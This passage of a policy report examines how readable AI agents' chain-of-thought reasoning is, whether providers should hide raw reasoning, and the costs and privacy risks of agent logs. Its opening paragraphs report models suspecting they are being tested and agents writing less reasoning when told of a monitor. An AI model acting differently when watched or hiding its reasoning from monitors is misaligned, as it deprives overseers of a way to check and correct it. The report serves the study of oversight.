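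Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be being tested. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when they were told about a monitor.

The cause of GPT-6 Astra's decline is uncertain. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) suggests that more capable models may need fewer written steps, or that OpenAI may have used a looped design. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed a news report blaming a new technique and said it had not reduced the written reasoning on purpose.

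OpenAI's research suggests that the problem will grow. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Some design changes had the same effect. Training with rewards, or on text from other models, could improve a model's control over what it writes.

Some evidence points the other way. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) found that whether unwritten reasoning was harder to monitor depended on the task and the monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training can make written reasoning more informative, even in models where it had become less so. Developers may therefore be able to restore some of this information in later models, but researchers don't yet know whether the gains survive further training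 or deliberate evasion.

### Should providers hide the raw reasoning?

OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning from customers since September 2024, when it released its first reasoning models. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2024) in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, OpenAI said it wanted to monitor the reasoning for behavior such as manipulating the user, so it could not train the model to make its reasoning comply with OpenAI's policies. It also said it didn't want to show customers reasoning that hadn't been trained to comply.

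The argument is plausible, because if customers could read every offensive or mistaken thought, OpenAI would face pressure to train the model to write more acceptable ones. Korbak and colleagues saw the same danger and made no recommendation for or against showing reasoning to users. But OpenAI also cited competitive advantage as a reason for hiding the text, and the argument about training pressure doesn't justify hiding it from auditors who agree to keep it confidential.

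Customers may receive a summary of an agent's reasoning, but they can't compare it with the original, so they lose a way to check their own agents. A company that builds its own monitor has to rely mainly on the agents' actions, as the monitor in UK AISI's sandbox experiment did.

Outside researchers can't check the provider's tests either. Davies and Bearman looked for five measures in the publications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each measure was reported by at least one company, but no company reported all five, and differences in method made the results hard to compare. Davies and Bearman recommend giving raw reasoning to qualified outsiders, such as government testers and accredited researchers. Some developers have already shared it with METR, a non-profit evaluator, under agreed terms.

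The provider can start storing reasoning, or share it with auditors, whenever it chooses. If it still has the keys, it may also be able to recover old reasoning from the encrypted copies customers hold. Reasoning that a model never wrote down is harder to recover. A provider that kept the exact conversation and the weights could rerun the model on the same text and inspect its internal numbers, but researchers can't yet reliably translate those numbers into reasons.

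### Objections to keeping more records

Surveillance is the most serious objection to agent identifiers. If every agent carried its user's name, websites could follow that person across the internet. The operator could give each website a code instead of a name, with each code working only on that site, and disclose the user's identity only when the law requires it. This would protect the user from the websites, but the operator could still see everywhere the agent goes. Detailed logs and memories create a similar risk, so companies need limits on who can read them and how long they are kept.

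Most action logs are cheap to store. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, with 10 kilobytes of text for each, produces less than four gigabytes a year, which costs about a dollar a year to store at ordinary cloud prices. Reviewing and protecting the records costs more. Axios reported that a researcher who examined the Hugging Face incident concluded that agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without AI.

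Small developers could lose access to websites that accept only agents from a few well-known companies. Anyone can create a signing key, but each website decides which keys to trust. Websites could reduce this risk by judging an agent's behaviour as well as its operator's name, and by publishing their admission rules. Users of open-weight models would still have trouble if websites required a large provider to vouch for each agent.

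A standard set too early could preserve a poor design, as MCP's first version did with sessions. The risk is lower if the standard fixes only what to record and leaves the method open. Davies and Bearman chose this approach for reasoning so that developers could adopt better tests as researchers invent them. Korbak and colleagues also warned that firmly committing to preserve today's form of reasoning might rule out safer ways to train models.

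However, publishing the results may not be enough to protect readable reasoning. Davies and Bearman had hoped that, with disclosure, a decline would damage a developer's reputation. OpenAI disclosed the decline in GPT-6 Astra, drew heavy criticism, and released the model anyway.
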